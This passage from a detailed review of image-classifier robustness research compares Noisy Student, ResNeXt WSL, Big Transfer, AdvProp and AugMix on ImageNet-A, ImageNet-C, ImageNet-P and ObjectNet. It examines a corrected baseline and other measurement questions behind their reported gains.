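| ResNeXt WSL, width 48 | 85.4% | 61.0% | 45.7 | 61.8 | 27.8 |

Adding the Instagram photographs without changing the design (the first two rows) raised ImageNet-A accuracy by 35.2 points and lowered the mCE by 14.9. Going from the smallest Instagram model to the largest added another 15.6 points on ImageNet-A and lowered the mCE by a further 6.0. On ImageNet-P, the increase in size lowered the mFR by 11.0, more than the 7.3 from adding the photographs.

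The relative mCE, which counts only the errors that corruption adds, fell from 91.1 to 65.6 when the training data changed and hardly moved after that. So the Instagram models score better partly because corruption adds fewer errors, not only because they make fewer mistakes on clean images.

Before Facebook's models, the best ImageNet-C score Orhan listed was an mCE of 60.4. It came from Patch Gaussian, a method designed for robustness that adds noise to patches of the training images. Facebook's largest model beat it by almost 15 points, although Facebook had not trained it for robustness. Google therefore used ResNeXt WSL as its baseline on all three sets.

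Orhan says the models learned from about 1 billion Instagram photographs, while Xie and colleagues say 3.5 billion. The difference affects a claim in one version of the Noisy Student paper that the previous best method used an order of magnitude more data. Google's collection has 300 million images, so 3.5 billion is almost 12 times as many, but 1 billion is only a little over three times as many.

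### Why 16.6% became 61.0%

In July, Orhan reported accuracies on ImageNet-A of 16.6% for Facebook's largest model and 2.3% for the ordinary ResNeXt-101, and he called them very low. In December he reported 61.0% and 10.2% for the same models and called the improvement from Instagram training substantial. In both versions he says he scored the models only on the 200 classes in ImageNet-A. He doesn't explain the change in the December version.

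The December scores are very probably correct. The researchers who made ImageNet-A also tested the same ordinary ResNeXt-101, and *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials* lists it at 10.2%, the same as Orhan's later figure. It also lists a narrower ResNeXt-101 at 5.85%, so 2.3% for the wider one looks too low.

The mistake seems to have been in how Orhan scored ImageNet-A. His ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P scores did not change between the two versions, so he had presumably loaded and run the models correctly. The two ImageNet-A scores rose by similar factors, 3.7 and 4.4, which would be odd if one model had been faulty.

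One possible reason the baseline changed is how the scoring handled the 800 ImageNet classes that are missing from ImageNet-A. A ResNeXt gives probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and according to the December version, the scoring in effect sets the probabilities of those 800 to zero. Suppose a model gives a photograph of a lynx 50% for snow leopard, 40% for lynx and 10% for Persian cat. Snow leopard is not one of the 200 classes in ImageNet-A, so the model's best remaining guess is lynx, and the answer counts as correct. If the scoring included all 1,000 classes, the same answer would count as wrong. A mix-up in the numbering of the classes would also have lowered every model's score. Both explanations are guesses, and the second is at least as likely as the first.

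Xie and colleagues took the 16.6% from the version of Orhan's paper available at the time. In hindsight, the number was suspiciously low. Hendrycks and colleagues had measured 14.2% for a ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet alone, with an added module that reweights the network's internal features. If 16.6% were right, a billion Instagram photographs and a much larger network would have improved accuracy by only 2.4 points.

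The acknowledgements in the first version of the Noisy Student paper list only Cihang Xie for help with the robustness evaluation. A later version adds Hendrycks, the lead creator of the test set, and Orhan, the source of the baseline, so both helped with the revised comparison. Orhan submitted his corrected paper on 9 December, four weeks after Google's first version appeared.

### What the correction did to the argument

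The first version reported a gain of 57.6 points between two models that differ in network, size, training images and training method. The score of an EfficientNet-L2 trained only on labeled images lets us split that gain in two.

| ImageNet-A accuracy | First version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt WSL | 16.6% | 61.0% |
| EfficientNet-L2, labeled images only | 49.6% | 49.6% |
| EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student | 74.2% | 83.7% |
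| Change from ResNeXt WSL to plain EfficientNet-L2 | +33.0 points | −11.4 points |
| Change from adding Noisy Student | +24.6 points | +34.1 points |
| Total gain over ResNeXt WSL | +57.6 points | +22.7 points |

Even by the first version's own numbers, a Google network without Noisy Student training scored 33.0 points higher than Facebook's model, which is more than half of the 57.6-point gain. A reader of the abstract could easily have credited the whole gain to the new method.

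The correction erases that 33.0-point lead and puts the plain Google network behind ResNeXt WSL. The first version said that weakly labeled data gave only modest gains. That was a fair reading when ResNeXt WSL was listed at 16.6%, since a network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labeled photographs scored three times as high, but the corrected score of 61.0% shows it is wrong. Orhan's comparison of the two width-8 models also contradicts it, because the Instagram photographs alone more than quadrupled the score.

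Plain EfficientNet-L2 and ResNeXt WSL are almost equal on ImageNet, at 85.5% and 85.4%. They are also close on the synthetic tests with 224-pixel images, with an mCE of 47.5 against 45.7 and an mFR of 27.2 against 27.8. They differ much more on ImageNet-A, where ResNeXt WSL, which was trained on Instagram photographs, scores 11.4 points higher. The networks also differ in design, so the photographs may not be the whole reason. But the wide range of everyday pictures on Instagram could plausibly give a model an advantage on unusual real photographs that doesn't extend to artificial blur and noise.

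Google trained and tested both EfficientNet-L2 models, so the correction does not affect the comparison between them, which is the better evidence for Noisy Student.

### The same network with and without Noisy Student

The next table gives the later version's scores for the two EfficientNet-L2 models, with ResNeXt WSL alongside. The ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P images come in two sizes, 224 and 299 pixels across, and Orhan's published scores are for the smaller size.

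| Test | ResNeXt WSL | EfficientNet-L2, labeled images only | EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 85.4% | 85.5% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet-A accuracy | 61.0% | 49.6% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet-A, correct class among first five guesses | – | 78.6% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet-C mCE, 224 pixels | 45.7 | 47.5 | 30.0 |
| ImageNet-C mCE, 299 pixels | – | 42.5 | 28.3 |
| ImageNet-P mFR, 224 pixels | 27.8 | 27.2 | 14.2 |
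| ImageNet-P mFR, 299 pixels | – | 23.7 | 12.2 |

With the architecture fixed, Noisy Student added 34.1 points on ImageNet-A. On the smaller corrupted images it lowered the mCE by 17.5 points, and the model's first guess changed about half as often along the ImageNet-P sequences. Sampling error cannot explain differences of this size. On 7,500 photographs, the standard error of an accuracy near 84% is about 0.4 points, and 34.1 points amount to more than 2,500 photographs. (The gain was far smaller against deliberate attacks, where accuracy under a fairly strong one went from 1.1% to 4.4%.)

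The plain network put the correct class first for about half of the ImageNet-A photographs, and among its first five guesses for nearly four fifths. In many of its failures, it ranked the correct class a little too low rather than missing the object entirely.

The two EfficientNet-L2 models still differ in several ways. The student learned from 81 million more photographs, with soft labels from successively better teachers. It trained under noise on all of them, and it used much more computing power. Xie and colleagues removed the noise in a separate experiment, but they used the smaller EfficientNet-B5 and reported only ordinary ImageNet accuracy. They did not report an EfficientNet-L2 trained on the extra photographs without noise, so nobody can tell from their results how much of the 34.1 points came from the noise.

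Orhan's figures suggest that extra photographs can help a great deal without a teacher model. His two width-8 models differ by 35.2 points on ImageNet-A, about the same as the gain from Noisy Student, and Facebook's training used no teacher. It used hashtags written by people, while Noisy Student's extra labels all came from models. A model's labels can apparently work as well as hashtags, at least when the teacher has first learned from ImageNet's human labels. However, the starting points were very different, so the similarity of the two gains may be a coincidence.

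### Overlap between the training noise and the tests

Noisy Student and the plain EfficientNet-L2 were both trained with RandAugment, which distorts images, so the student's advantage on ImageNet-C's distorted images is less likely to come from that training alone. In an appendix, Xie and colleagues described the overlap between RandAugment's operations and the test sets as small. For ImageNet-C, they listed contrast, brightness and sharpness as the overlapping operations, and added that Facebook had also used contrast and brightness changes for ResNeXt WSL.

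For ImageNet-C the overlap is indeed too small to explain the result. Only brightness and contrast are among the 15 official corruptions. If the plain network's errors on those two were average, eliminating them altogether would lower its mCE by about 6 points:

$$\frac{2 \times 47.5}{15} \approx 6.3.$$

The actual drop was 17.5, so the student must also have improved on some of the corruptions it had not practiced.

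The ImageNet-P result is less clear. Xie and colleagues listed three of its ten kinds of sequence, brightness, translation and rotation, as shared with the training distortions. By the same reasoning, perfect stability on all three would lower the mFR by about 8 points, and the actual drop was 13.0. That still leaves a real improvement on the other kinds of sequence, but training on the shared distortions could account for a good part of the drop. The student also had far more of this training than the plain network, because it was trained on distorted versions of 81 million additional photographs.

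### Image size

The abstract's mCE figures, 45.7 and 28.3, come from tests on images of different sizes. Facebook's ResNeXt WSL was tested on 224-pixel versions of the corrupted photographs, and Google's Noisy Student on 299-pixel versions, which were enlarged to the size it had trained on. On 224-pixel images, Noisy Student's mCE is 30.0, so the fair gain over ResNeXt WSL is 15.7 points rather than 17.4. On ImageNet-P, the fair gain is 13.6 points rather than 15.6.

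These corrections are small, and Xie and colleagues printed the figures for both sizes. They also labeled the 224-pixel result on ImageNet-P a direct comparison. But image size made more difference to the plain EfficientNet-L2, whose mCE fell from 47.5 at 224 pixels to 42.5 at 299. It was slightly worse than ResNeXt WSL at the smaller size, but would have appeared better at the larger one.

### The share of errors removed

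Xie and colleagues wrote that their gain in accuracy had an "outsized impact on robustness". The later abstract seems to bear this out, with 2.0 points gained on ImageNet and 22.7 on ImageNet-A. But a model that is already right 86.4% of the time has only 13.6 points left to gain, while one at 61.0% has 39.0. A fairer comparison is the share of the remaining errors that the new model removes:

$$\frac{E_{\text{old}} - E_{\text{new}}}{E_{\text{old}}},$$

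where $E_{\text{old}}$ and $E_{\text{new}}$ are the error rates of the two models. On ImageNet the error fell from 13.6% to 11.6%, a reduction of about 15%. On ImageNet-A it fell from 39.0% to 16.3%, a reduction of about 58%.

The ImageNet figure uses the FixRes model as its baseline because that model held the record. With the original ResNeXt WSL as the baseline on every test, the ImageNet reduction is 21%. The next table shows this comparison and the one between the two EfficientNet-L2 models. For ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, it uses the 224-pixel scores and shows the reductions in mCE and mFR.

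| Noisy Student compared with | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt WSL | 21% | 58% | 34% | 49% |
| EfficientNet-L2, labeled images only | 20% | 68% | 37% | 48% |

In both rows, Noisy Student removed a larger share of the errors on the robustness sets than on ImageNet, so the claim of an outsized effect still holds with the corrected baseline. Two baselines are not enough to tell whether the effect is larger than we would expect from a model's ordinary accuracy.

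The correction also looks less dramatic when the gain is measured as the share of errors removed. In the first version, the ImageNet-A error fell from 83.4% to 25.8%, a reduction of 69%. When the baseline changed, the gain in points shrank by three fifths, but the share of errors removed only fell to 58%, partly because the later model was better.

Noisy Student's final scores were 88.4% on ImageNet and 83.7% on ImageNet-A. The gap between its accuracy on ordinary and difficult photographs is larger than the 4.7 points between these scores, because ImageNet-A's 200 classes are easier to tell apart than the full 1,000. Even ordinary classifiers usually get more than 90% on regular photographs of those 200 classes.

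## What did Big Transfer show about robustness?

Big Transfer, or BiT, is a Google recipe for training one large image classifier on a general collection of labeled photographs and then adapting it to many tasks with little extra computation. Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Large Scale Learning of General Visual Representations for Transfer*, a few weeks after the first Noisy Student paper, and reported no scores on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-C. Their main robustness test, which they added in a later version, was ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual poses and places. BiT's first five guesses included the right class for 80.0% of them. In July 2020, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues at Google tested BiT on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They found that more training images help a great deal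 on both sets, provided the network is also large.

### The recipe

BiT training has two stages: pre-training, a long round on a large general dataset, and fine-tuning, a short round that adapts the network to a specific task. Kolesnikov and colleagues pre-trained on three datasets of very different sizes.

| Model | Pre-training data | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-S | ImageNet | 1.28 million | 1,000 |
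| BiT-M | ImageNet-21k, a larger public collection | 14.2 million | about 21,000 |
| BiT-L | JFT-300M | about 300 million | 18,291 |

The networks are ordinary ResNets, made deeper and wider. The largest, ResNet-152x4, has 930 million parameters and 152 layers, each four times the usual width.

Larger datasets also need longer training. On the usual ImageNet schedule, a network trains on roughly 100 million images, counting repeats. With that much training, a network pre-trained on ImageNet-21k did worse on ImageNet than one pre-trained on ImageNet alone, and only longer training reversed the order. On JFT, progress that was not visible after eight GPU-weeks could become obvious after eight GPU-months. BiT-L was trained for 40 passes over JFT, or about 12 billion images.

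The one unusual part of the network is its normalization layers, which keep the signals inside it in a steady range. Most image classifiers at the time used batch normalization, which rescales each signal by its average and spread over a batch of images. BiT's networks were so large that each chip handled only eight images at a time, too few for reliable averages. The averages also have to change when the network moves to a new task. Group normalization avoids both problems because it treats each image separately. It divides the network's channels into groups and rescales every signal $x_i$ in group $g$ by that group's mean and standard deviation:

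$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_g}{\sigma_g}.$$

Weight standardization does something similar to the weights of each filter. Kolesnikov and colleagues compared the four possible combinations on ResNet-50, using batches of 4,096 images spread over 128 chips. They measured accuracy on ImageNet and, after fine-tuning, on VTAB, a suite of 19 varied tasks with 1,000 labeled examples each.

| Normalization | ImageNet | VTAB average |
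|---|---|---|
| Batch | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| Batch, with weight standardization | 75.8% | 66.8% |
| Group | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| Group, with weight standardization | 76.0% | 70.4% |

The combination that BiT uses scores only 0.4 points higher than plain batch normalization on ImageNet, but 2.7 points higher on new tasks.

For fine-tuning, a fixed rule replaces the usual search for good settings. The learning rate and batch size are always the same, and the rule sets three other things from the size of the images and the number of labeled examples:

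- The image resolution. BiT-L enlarges all but very small images to 512 pixels and trains on 480-pixel crops.
- The length of training: 500 steps for fewer than 20,000 examples, 10,000 steps for fewer than 500,000, and 20,000 steps above that.
- The use of MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels. The rule leaves it out for the smallest datasets.

On ImageNet, 20,000 steps are only about eight passes over the training images. Not tuning the settings lowers accuracy a little. A random search over them raised BiT-L's VTAB average from 76.3% to 78.7%.

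### JFT with and without its labels

BiT-L and Noisy Student both drew on JFT-300M, but they used it in different ways.

| | BiT-L | Noisy Student (EfficientNet-L2) |
|---|---|---|
| JFT images used | about 300 million | 81 million, chosen by a small classifier |
| Labels for those images | JFT's own, in 18,291 classes | a teacher's, in ImageNet's 1,000 classes |
| Role of ImageNet's labels | fine-tuning at the end | training in every cycle |
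| Parameters | 930 million | 480 million |
| ImageNet accuracy | 87.5% | 88.4% |

About 20% of JFT's labels are noisy, but they cover many things that ImageNet has no class for. Noisy Student's teacher could label images only with ImageNet's classes. Kolesnikov and colleagues therefore called Noisy Student a specialist, which has to repeat its compute-intensive training for each new task, while BiT is pre-trained only once for all of them.

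Noisy Student scored 0.9 points higher than Big Transfer on ImageNet with about half as many parameters. The two models also differ in architecture and in how heavily their training distorts the images, so we cannot tell from this result whether JFT's own labels are better or worse than a teacher's.

### What the BiT paper reported

Kolesnikov and colleagues led with ImageNet accuracy, the VTAB average and learning from very few examples. In *Open-Sourcing BiT*, a Google blog post, Beyer and Kolesnikov (2020) reported a VTAB gain of 5.8 points over the previous best. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, BiT-L reached 64% accuracy after fine-tuning on one picture per class, and 95% with five.

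Memorized test images do not explain BiT-L's high ImageNet accuracy, which the first version of the paper gave as 87.8%. For the later model, Kolesnikov and colleagues removed from JFT almost 50,000 images that were identical or nearly identical to test images in any of their tasks, and the results did not change drastically. When they instead removed the 6,470 near-duplicates from ImageNet's validation set, the accuracy of the model trained on all of JFT went from 87.8% to 87.9%.

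The main text of the first version of Big Transfer has no robustness test, although it cites Noisy Student's 87.4% on ImageNet and the Noisy Student abstract mentions ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C. The later version added ObjectNet and, in a supplement, a test with objects on odd backgrounds. Neither the main text nor the supplement mentions ImageNet-A or ImageNet-C.

Kolesnikov and colleagues did not say why they chose ObjectNet. They may have liked that its photographs came from crowd workers rather than from a search for images that a classifier got wrong. All seven BiT researchers later worked on the study by Djolonga and colleagues, which criticized ImageNet-A for "a strong selection bias" because its creators had picked images that ResNets, the same kind of network as BiT, got wrong.

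ObjectNet has 18,574 photographs in 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet's. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the model's top five predictions include the correct class. All the models were fine-tuned on ImageNet, with no ObjectNet photographs.

| Network | BiT-S (1.28 million images) | BiT-M (14 million) | BiT-L (300 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50x1 | 51.8% | 56.4% | 59.5% |
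| ResNet-50x3 | 54.7% | 62.4% | 71.1% |
| ResNet-101x3 | 56.4% | 66.4% | 75.6% |
| ResNet-152x4 | 57.0% | 69.0% | 80.0% |

The 80.0% was almost 25 points above the previous best, according to Beyer and Kolesnikov. Most of the improvement came from combining more images with a larger network. Training on JFT instead of ImageNet alone added 7.7 points for the smallest network and 23.0 for the largest. Moving from the smallest network to the largest added 5.2 points with ImageNet alone and 20.5 with JFT.

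Top-5 accuracy is lenient, and BiT-L's first guess was right for only 58.7% of the photographs. Clutter probably caused some of the mistakes, since a model may name another object in the same room. When Kolesnikov and colleagues cropped each photograph to the target object, top-1 accuracy rose to 63.8% and top-5 accuracy to 85.1%.

In its supplement, Big Transfer tests models on 3,321 pictures made by pasting 81 objects from 20 classes onto 41 backgrounds, such as a kitchen, a street at night or an underwater scene. Models pre-trained on ImageNet stopped improving on these pictures even as their ordinary accuracy rose, while models pre-trained on more images kept improving. The predictions of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet tended to include things that suited the background but were not in the picture. BiT-L more often named the pasted object with confidence.

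### Testing data, network size and training length separately

BiT-L differs from an ordinary ResNet-50 in its training images, size and training length, so we cannot tell from its ObjectNet score alone how much each contributed. Djolonga and colleagues varied all three. They pre-trained a ResNet-50 and the much larger ResNet-101x3 on 1.28 million to 13 million images from ImageNet-21k, for about 112,000 to 1.12 million steps, and then fine-tuned every model on ImageNet with BiT's rule.

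The conference version of *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* gives the results as the share of errors removed. For ResNet-101x3 on ImageNet-A, the reductions relative to the model with the fewest images and shortest training were:

| Training steps | 1.28 million images | 5.2 million | 13 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112,000 | 0% | 13.8% | 20.7% |
| 457,000 | 2.6% | 21.2% | 28.9% |
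| 1,120,000 | 0.3% | 10.8% | 31.6% |

Using ten times as many images without training longer removed about a fifth of the errors. Training ten times longer on the original number of images removed almost none, and doing both removed nearly a third. With 5.2 million images, the longest training schedule did worse than the middle one, probably because the network had begun to overfit.

Djolonga and colleagues wrote in summary that more data and longer training together reduced error by 20–30%, but their figures for individual tests range from 14% on one video measure to 38.7% on ImageNet-C. They also wrote that larger networks reduced error by 5–20%, but the reduction ranged from 8% to 28% with 13 million images and the longest training.

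BiT's improvement on ImageNet-C must come from better recognition in general, because BiT was trained without artificial noise, blur or fog, and without the changes of brightness and contrast that Noisy Student's training included. Its pre-training only crops, resizes and mirrors images, and fine-tuning adds MixUp.

The same training also improved accuracy on ordinary photographs. Kolesnikov and colleagues had pre-trained a ResNet-101x3 on ImageNet and on ImageNet-21k with nearly the same two budgets, and its ImageNet accuracy rose from 80.3% to 84.5%. That increase removed about 21% of the errors, compared with 25% on ObjectNet, 32% on ImageNet-A and 39% on ImageNet-C. Djolonga and colleagues described the ImageNet gains from scale as marginal, and four points may look marginal beside the gains elsewhere, but the differences are smaller when measured as the share of errors removed.

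Images from JFT helped somewhat less than the same number from ImageNet-21k, but JFT has over 20 times as many images in total. With 13 million JFT images and the longest training, errors fell by 23.8% on ImageNet-A and 30.8% on ImageNet-C. (A caption attributes these figures to ResNet-50, but the text presents them as the counterpart of the ResNet-101x3 results, which is more plausible.)

### Why another team found that more data helped little

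Hendrycks and colleagues, who created ImageNet-A, were less optimistic about extra data. Pre-training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21k before fine-tuning it on ImageNet raised its ImageNet-A accuracy from 2.17% to 11.41%. Ten times more labeled data had added less than ten percentage points, and they concluded that changes in network design were more promising.

Measuring one result in percentage points and the other as a share of errors explains almost none of the disagreement. Accuracy started so low that a gain of 9.24 percentage points removes nearly the same share of the errors, 9.4%, which is far below the 31.6% for ResNet-101x3.

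Network size accounts for much more. Djolonga and colleagues also published the share of errors removed by going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101x3, which lets us calculate how ResNet-50 responded to more data. The baseline in the next table is a ResNet-50 trained on 1.28 million images with the shortest training. ImageNet-V2 is a newer test set that other researchers collected the same way as ImageNet's validation set.

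| Share of errors removed by | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A larger network only | 1% | 8% | 10% | 5% |
| Ten times the images and training only | 11% | 21% | 26% | 15% |
| Both | 32% | 44% | 39% | 29% |

For ResNet-50, the reduction on ImageNet-A is 11%, compared with the 9.4% that Hendrycks and colleagues found. It would have been only 3% with the shortest training, so the length of their pre-training could explain the small difference. The two teams' measurements agree fairly well, and the less favorable conclusion holds for a ResNet-50.

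Kolesnikov and colleagues had warned about this in the first version of the BiT paper. Their ResNet-50 did no better when trained on JFT than on the much smaller ImageNet-21k, and they noted that anyone who tested only networks of the usual size might conclude that more data would not help further. Orhan's results with Facebook's models fit the same pattern. Training on Instagram photographs removed about 39% of the ImageNet-A errors of a ResNeXt-101, which is considerably larger than ResNet-50.

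The way ImageNet-A was built may also have limited ResNet-50's improvement on it. Extra images and training removed about 32% of the large network's errors on both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V2, but for ResNet-50 they removed 26% on ImageNet-V2 and only 11% on ImageNet-A. A ResNet-50 with better training may still make some of the same mistakes as the ResNet-50s used to filter the photographs. The photographs may also be harder and need a larger network.

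Hendrycks and colleagues were right that network design matters. Res2Net-152, trained only on ImageNet, reached 22.4% on ImageNet-A, about twice the score of the ResNet-50 trained on ten times the data. But they did not test a larger or better network with more data, the combination that gave Djolonga and colleagues their largest gains.

The kind of extra data matters too. Hendrycks and colleagues pre-trained another ResNet-50 on Places365, a large collection of scenes such as kitchens and beaches, and it scored 1.56% on ImageNet-A. Even after fine-tuning on 80% of ImageNet-A's photographs, a ResNet-50 got less than 2% of the others right.

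### Image resolution

Some failures on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet have more to do with how large objects appear than with what a network has learned to recognize. Training usually enlarges random crops of images, while testing uses a fixed crop from the center, so objects tend to look smaller in testing than in training. Djolonga and colleagues tested models at eight resolutions, from 64 to 768 pixels. They also tried FixRes, which briefly trains a model further with the same cropping as in the test.

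Choosing the best resolution raised accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet for most models, and FixRes often raised it further, although it made little difference on ImageNet. BiT's fine-tuning already includes a step similar to FixRes, and its recommended resolution was nearly always the best, except on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, where a different one helped considerably. Higher resolution did not help on ImageNet-C, because its images are only 224 pixels wide and enlarging them adds no detail.

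These gains are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test scores to pick the best resolution, which they acknowledged nobody could do in practice.

### SI-Score

Djolonga and colleagues made a test set called SI-Score to find out what larger models do better. They pasted 614 objects from 62 classes onto 867 natural backgrounds and changed the object's size, position or rotation, one at a time. This gave 611,608 images.

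A ResNet-50 pre-trained on 1.3 million images was very sensitive to all three. When an object covered a tenth of the picture, accuracy was 40% of its level for objects that filled the picture. Rotating an object by 20 degrees reduced accuracy by about a sixth, and rotating it by 140 degrees reduced accuracy by nearly half.

The larger ResNet-101x3 scored 47% on small objects, compared with 40% for the smaller network, but without more data it was about as sensitive to rotation. With more training images, both networks performed more evenly across object sizes, positions and angles, and the larger one improved more. Both gained most on small objects. This is a plausible reason for the gains on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, where objects are often small, off-center or at odd angles. The researchers did not check whether the photographs that the larger models newly got right were of this kind.

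### How much the tests add to ImageNet accuracy

Djolonga and colleagues also asked whether so many robustness tests are necessary. They ran 39 models from 12 families on 23 robustness measures and the 19 VTAB tasks. The models included BiT at all three data scales and Noisy Student up to EfficientNet-B7, but not the EfficientNet-L2 model that produced Noisy Student's headline results. Sixteen of the measures came from ImageNet-C, one for each of its 15 corruptions and one for their average. The others were ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and four measures based on video. Two of the video measures counted an answer as correct only if the model also classified the neighboring frames correctly, up to ten on each side.

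The tests ranked the models in much the same order. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C each had a rank correlation of 0.93 with ordinary ImageNet accuracy, where 1 means identical rankings. Their correlation with each other was 0.97, although ImageNet-C adds artificial defects to its images and ImageNet-A uses unaltered photographs. ImageNet accuracy explained 75.2% of the variation in scores across all the measures. Most of the rest looked like random variation plus a single factor shared by the tests.

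The researchers then trained a simple statistical classifier to guess which family a model belonged to, first from its ImageNet accuracy alone and then from that accuracy plus one robustness score. Most scores improved the guesses only slightly. The video measures helped most, followed by ObjectNet and ImageNet-V2. The ImageNet-C average ranked 13th of the 23 scores, and ImageNet-A ranked 18th.

That is a weak result for two such popular tests, but it only concerns how well they identify a model's family. A test can do that poorly and still correctly measure how often a model fails on difficult photographs. The 39 models came from 12 families, which left only about three examples of each to learn from, and Djolonga and colleagues cautioned that a different collection might give different results. ImageNet-A was probably at a further disadvantage because many of the models were variants of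 ResNet-50, which tend to score close to zero on it.

The robustness scores predicted how well a model would learn new tasks no better than ImageNet accuracy did. For VTAB's everyday photographs, ImageNet accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 with performance after fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 for ImageNet-C and 0.84 for ImageNet-A. For medical and satellite images, the correlations were 0.54, 0.43 and 0.42, in the same order. For tasks such as counting objects or judging distance, they were 0.42, 0.27 and 0.31.

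## Why did company researchers adopt these test sets so quickly?

Google researchers probably adopted ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C because the tests were easy to run and left room for large gains. Researchers could test any trained ImageNet classifier on them without more training, and most models still scored badly. Some of the Google researchers also knew people who had made or used the sets. In their papers, they describe the sets as harder than ImageNet but don't explain why they chose them over others, so their reasons have to be inferred from dates, acknowledgements and results. Nearly all the evidence concerns Google and its sister company DeepMind, since the scores for Facebook's models came from an outside researcher, Orhan.

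### The order of events

Two more papers from late 2019 matter here besides Noisy Student. In November Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, introduced AdvProp, a way to train classifiers partly on adversarial examples. In December Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, presented a method that blends distorted copies of training images. (The first author of the AdvProp paper is Cihang Xie, and the first author of the Noisy Student paper is Qizhe Xie.)

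| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | Hendrycks and Dietterich circulate the first version of ImageNet-C |
| March 2019 | Hendrycks and Dietterich release the final version, with ImageNet-P |
| June 2019 | Justin Gilmer and Ekin Cubuk of Google, with others, publish Patch Gaussian, which sets an ImageNet-C record |
| July 2019 | Hendrycks and colleagues release ImageNet-A, and Orhan tests Facebook's models |
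| 11 November 2019 | The first Noisy Student abstract gives scores on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P |
| Later in November 2019 | The AdvProp abstract gives gains on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C |
| December 2019 | AugMix appears, with results on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P |

A Google paper mentioned ImageNet-A in its abstract less than four months after the test set's release. Company researchers took longer to adopt ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian appeared eleven months after the first version of ImageNet-C, and Noisy Student appeared sixteen months after it.

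### AdvProp

Training on adversarial examples usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. When Cihang Xie and colleagues trained an EfficientNet-B3 only on adversarial examples, it reached 78.2% on ImageNet, compared with 81.7% after ordinary training. They suspected that batch normalization was the cause, because ordinary and adversarial images produce different signals and the averages over a mixed batch fit neither kind well.

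AdvProp therefore gives the network two sets of batch normalization layers, a main set for ordinary images and an auxiliary set for adversarial ones. All the other weights serve both. Each training step has three parts:

1. The software attacks the network through the auxiliary layers, looking for small changes to the images that increase its error.
2. The original images pass through the main layers, and the altered ones through the auxiliary layers.
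3. The software adds the two losses and updates the weights.

In symbols, training looks for weights $\theta$ that achieve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \max_{\epsilon \in S} L(\theta, x+\epsilon, y)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the loss on image $x$ with label $y$, and $S$ is the set of changes $\epsilon$ that the attack may make. The auxiliary layers add only 0.5% to the parameters of an EfficientNet-B7, and the finished model does without them.

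The next table shows B7 after ordinary training, adversarial training with a single set of normalization layers, and AdvProp. Stylized-ImageNet, the set of photographs with altered textures, is used here for testing, not training.

| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, one set of layers | AdvProp | AdvProp's gain over ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% | 0.7 |
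| ImageNet-C mCE (lower is better) | 59.4 | 56.0 | 52.9 | 6.5 |
| ImageNet-A accuracy | 37.7% | 40.4% | 44.7% | 7.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet accuracy | 21.8% | 25.1% | 26.6% | 4.8 |

The last column matches the abstract. (The introduction gives 9.0 for ImageNet-C and 5.0 for Stylized-ImageNet, which don't fit the detailed results.)

The separate layers improved B7's accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.1 points over ordinary adversarial training, too little to distinguish from chance. They improved its accuracy on ImageNet-A by 4.3 points and lowered its mCE on ImageNet-C by 3.1. Cihang Xie and colleagues used these differences, which ImageNet could no longer reveal, to argue that large networks still need the separate layers.

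The abstract's figures come from B7, the largest network in that comparison. On ImageNet-A, the four smallest networks gained between 0.1 and 1.1 points.

### AugMix

By December, Hendrycks was working with company researchers himself. The AugMix paper lists him and one co-author at DeepMind and the other four at Google.

AugMix sends each training image through three random chains of one to three operations each, such as rotation or reducing the number of tones. It blends the three results using random weights, then blends that mixture with the original. Blending adds variety and keeps the object recognizable, whereas a long chain of distortions can ruin the picture.

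The network also has to give similar answers for the original and two such blends. If $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are its class probabilities for the three images, and $M$ is their average, training adds a penalty in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{3}\Big(\mathrm{KL}[p_0\|M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M]\Big),$$

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The penalty is zero when all three agree.

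Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues removed contrast, color, brightness and sharpness changes from AugMix's list of operations because these overlap with ImageNet-C. They also used no noise or blur. With ResNet-50, AugMix lowered the mCE from 80.6 to 68.4, the mFR from 57.2 to 37.4, and the error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of the corruption test with small images, blending alone cut one network's error from 26.9% to 13.1%, and adding the penalty cut it to 11.2%.

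AdvProp's networks used AutoAugment, an older Google recipe that includes the operations AugMix removed. Its baseline networks also used AutoAugment, so this affects AdvProp's absolute ImageNet-C scores more than its gains over the baselines.

### The tests were cheap

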